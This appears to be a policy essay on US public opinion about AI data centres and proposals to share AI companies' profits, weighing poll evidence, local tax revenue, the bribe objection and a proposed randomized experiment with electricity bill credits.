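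Other polls ask whether people would like data centres more on better terms. About three-quarters would if developers offset local costs, according to Fernandez (2026), in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'*. E&E News reported that support among people open to a data centre halved if it added $10 a month to their bill. Virginia's auditors expect bills to rise by more than that by 2040, so a promise to cover the whole increase might matter a lot there.

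But electricity prices are only one reason people support or oppose data centres. In a poll described by Harvard's Salata Institute, people who expected a data centre to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who expected higher prices. The difference fell by about half after the researchers accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life.

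Public ownership of AI companies' shares is also popular. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports that 69% of 1,690 adults backed transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Support was 64% when the question named Sanders, according to Gizmodo. These results can't show that the fund would make anyone friendlier to the companies, because people who loathe them also have a strong reason to support it.

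### Communities that already get money

Data centres help to fund schools in Virginia, according to *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building* (Stan, 2026). Yet the share of the state's voters who would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community has fallen sharply from 69% in 2023, The Spokesman-Review reports. Opinion has soured even in regions far from the main cluster outside Washington, D.C. But voters that far away probably see little of the revenue, so their change of mind is weak evidence that compensation doesn't reduce hostility.

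Zhang and Siddiki, in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them*, found that people in northern Virginia who had lived near data centres for many years still resisted new ones and had specific wishes about how to regulate them.

Meta's data centre in Walton County, Georgia, generates about $10 million a year in property tax, a development official told Georgia Tech. That is about $100 a year for each of the county's roughly 100,000 residents, far less than the $10,000 that the median objector asked for.

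These cases don't prove that compensation fails. The host counties might have been angrier without the revenue, and none of these reports compares them with similar counties that hosted as many data centres but received less. The payments also go into a public budget, where residents hardly see them. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) cites research by Dokshin on fracking in New York. It found that residents were more likely to win a local ban where few landowners stood to earn money from gas leases. Money that reaches people directly may therefore weaken opposition more than money that goes to the county, though places with many leases could have differed in other ways.

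Miklian adds that companies usually get their way by threatening to build elsewhere, and that the threat stops working when residents expect little from the project. Residents would have more to lose if the developer shared more of the gains. But while some residents want time to study a proposal, others want no data centre at all, and better terms won't satisfy those who want none.

### What a payment would be worth

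Suppose AI companies have invested $1 trillion and together make $300 billion a year in profit. If a normal return is 10%, $100 billion of that profit is normal and $200 billion is exceptional. A 50% tax on the exceptional profit would raise $100 billion a year, or about $294 for each of 340 million Americans. OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet make such profits, so this is a guess about a prosperous future for the industry.

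A family of three would get about $880. That would more than cover the rise of $168 to $444 a year that Virginia's auditors expect in electricity bills. But a graduate who misses out on a $50,000 job would get back only 0.6% of her lost wages. Even the $1,000 that Sanders hopes for would replace only 2%.

The same $100 billion could give each person far more if it went to fewer people. If AI had caused all of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute counted, the people who would have held those jobs could each get about $67,000. But the government would have to identify people who were never hired, and everyone else would get nothing, including the millions who still have jobs but worry about losing them.

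The targeted payment should calm the people with the most reason to be angry if Juma is right that people resist loss. The universal payment might do better if, as the critics argue, people resent a few firms taking everything, since everyone would own a share. The evidence that losses matter more than concentration favours the targeted payment, but a politician who wants votes has good reason to pay everyone.

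### Would it look like a bribe?

Sanders dismissed Sam Altman's offer of a voluntary 5% of OpenAI's profits as buying off the public, according to The Next Web (2026). An earlier survey found that offering money can reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Swiss communities whether they would accept a nuclear waste site, and about half said yes. When the researchers added a yearly payment to the offer, only about a quarter did. They thought the money had displaced a sense of civic duty.

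Few people feel a civic duty to host AI data centres, so there is probably less sense of duty for payments to displace. Whether companies pay voluntarily or by law seems to matter more. In polling by the Rainey Center, a policy group, only 15% thought the voluntary pledge on electricity costs was sufficient, while 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. Two-thirds wanted the law to require benefit agreements before construction starts. A legal requirement makes a payment look more like rent than a favour the company can withdraw.

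### Complaints that money doesn't answer

Sanders's fund would give the public power as well as money. Newsday reported that its commissioners could use their votes to block company decisions that hurt Americans. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both aims but prefers a different remedy. However, a government with half the shares would profit whenever the companies grew, so it might regulate them more gently. European governments may have lost trust by both promoting and regulating biotechnology. The president would nominate the commissioners, and most Democrats doubt that the government can regulate AI under Trump. They would hardly be reassured if his nominees ran the fund, so it could become a partisan issue.

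The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that 57% of 1,007 likely voters would keep out a data centre that came with no rules on AI, but 38% would if it came with safety rules. Climate Power (2026), which campaigns for clean energy, found that opponents of data centres outnumbered supporters by 16 points if fossil fuels powered them, but supporters led by 25 points if clean energy did. Meta's gas power stations in Louisiana may therefore reduce complaints about bills but increase complaints about pollution.

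Each of these groups found that the condition it favours raises support. The Rainey Center got its largest shift, 31 points, by telling voters that modern data centres recycle water. Almost any reassuring detail in a question probably raises support for a while. The same doubt applies to the polls about money, in which hearing about community benefits moved opinion by 28 points.

Money can replace lost income more easily than a lost sense of identity. An illustrator who took pride in her drawing may accept a cheque and still resent the company whose software draws for her former clients.

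### An experiment that would test it

The existing studies measure support for a building or a law. None of them gives people a real share of AI's gains and then asks how they feel about the companies, let alone about the other party. An electricity company near a large data centre could fill much of this gap with four randomly chosen groups of customers:

1. The first gets a $300 credit on its bill, with a note that the data centre's owner chose to pay it.
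2. The second gets the same credit, with a note that the law required the owner to pay.
3. The third gets $300 with no explanation.
4. The fourth gets nothing.

Researchers would ask all four about the company, the data centre and both parties' supporters beforehand, a month later and a year later. The UVA National Security Institute has already used a before-and-after design with random assignment to compare the local investments people want from developers (*Data Center Opinion Monitor*, 2026).

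Detecting a change of five percentage points would take about 1,600 people in each group, so the credits would cost around $1.4 million. Detecting a five-point difference between Republicans' and Democrats' reactions would take roughly four times as many people.

If the first two groups became friendlier to the company than the third, sharing the gains would have an effect beyond the money itself, as the critics' argument implies. If the second group became friendlier than the first, that would give the bribe objection some support. If all three paid groups became friendlier by the same amount, people would have been glad of the $300, and it wouldn't have mattered much to them whose profits it came from.
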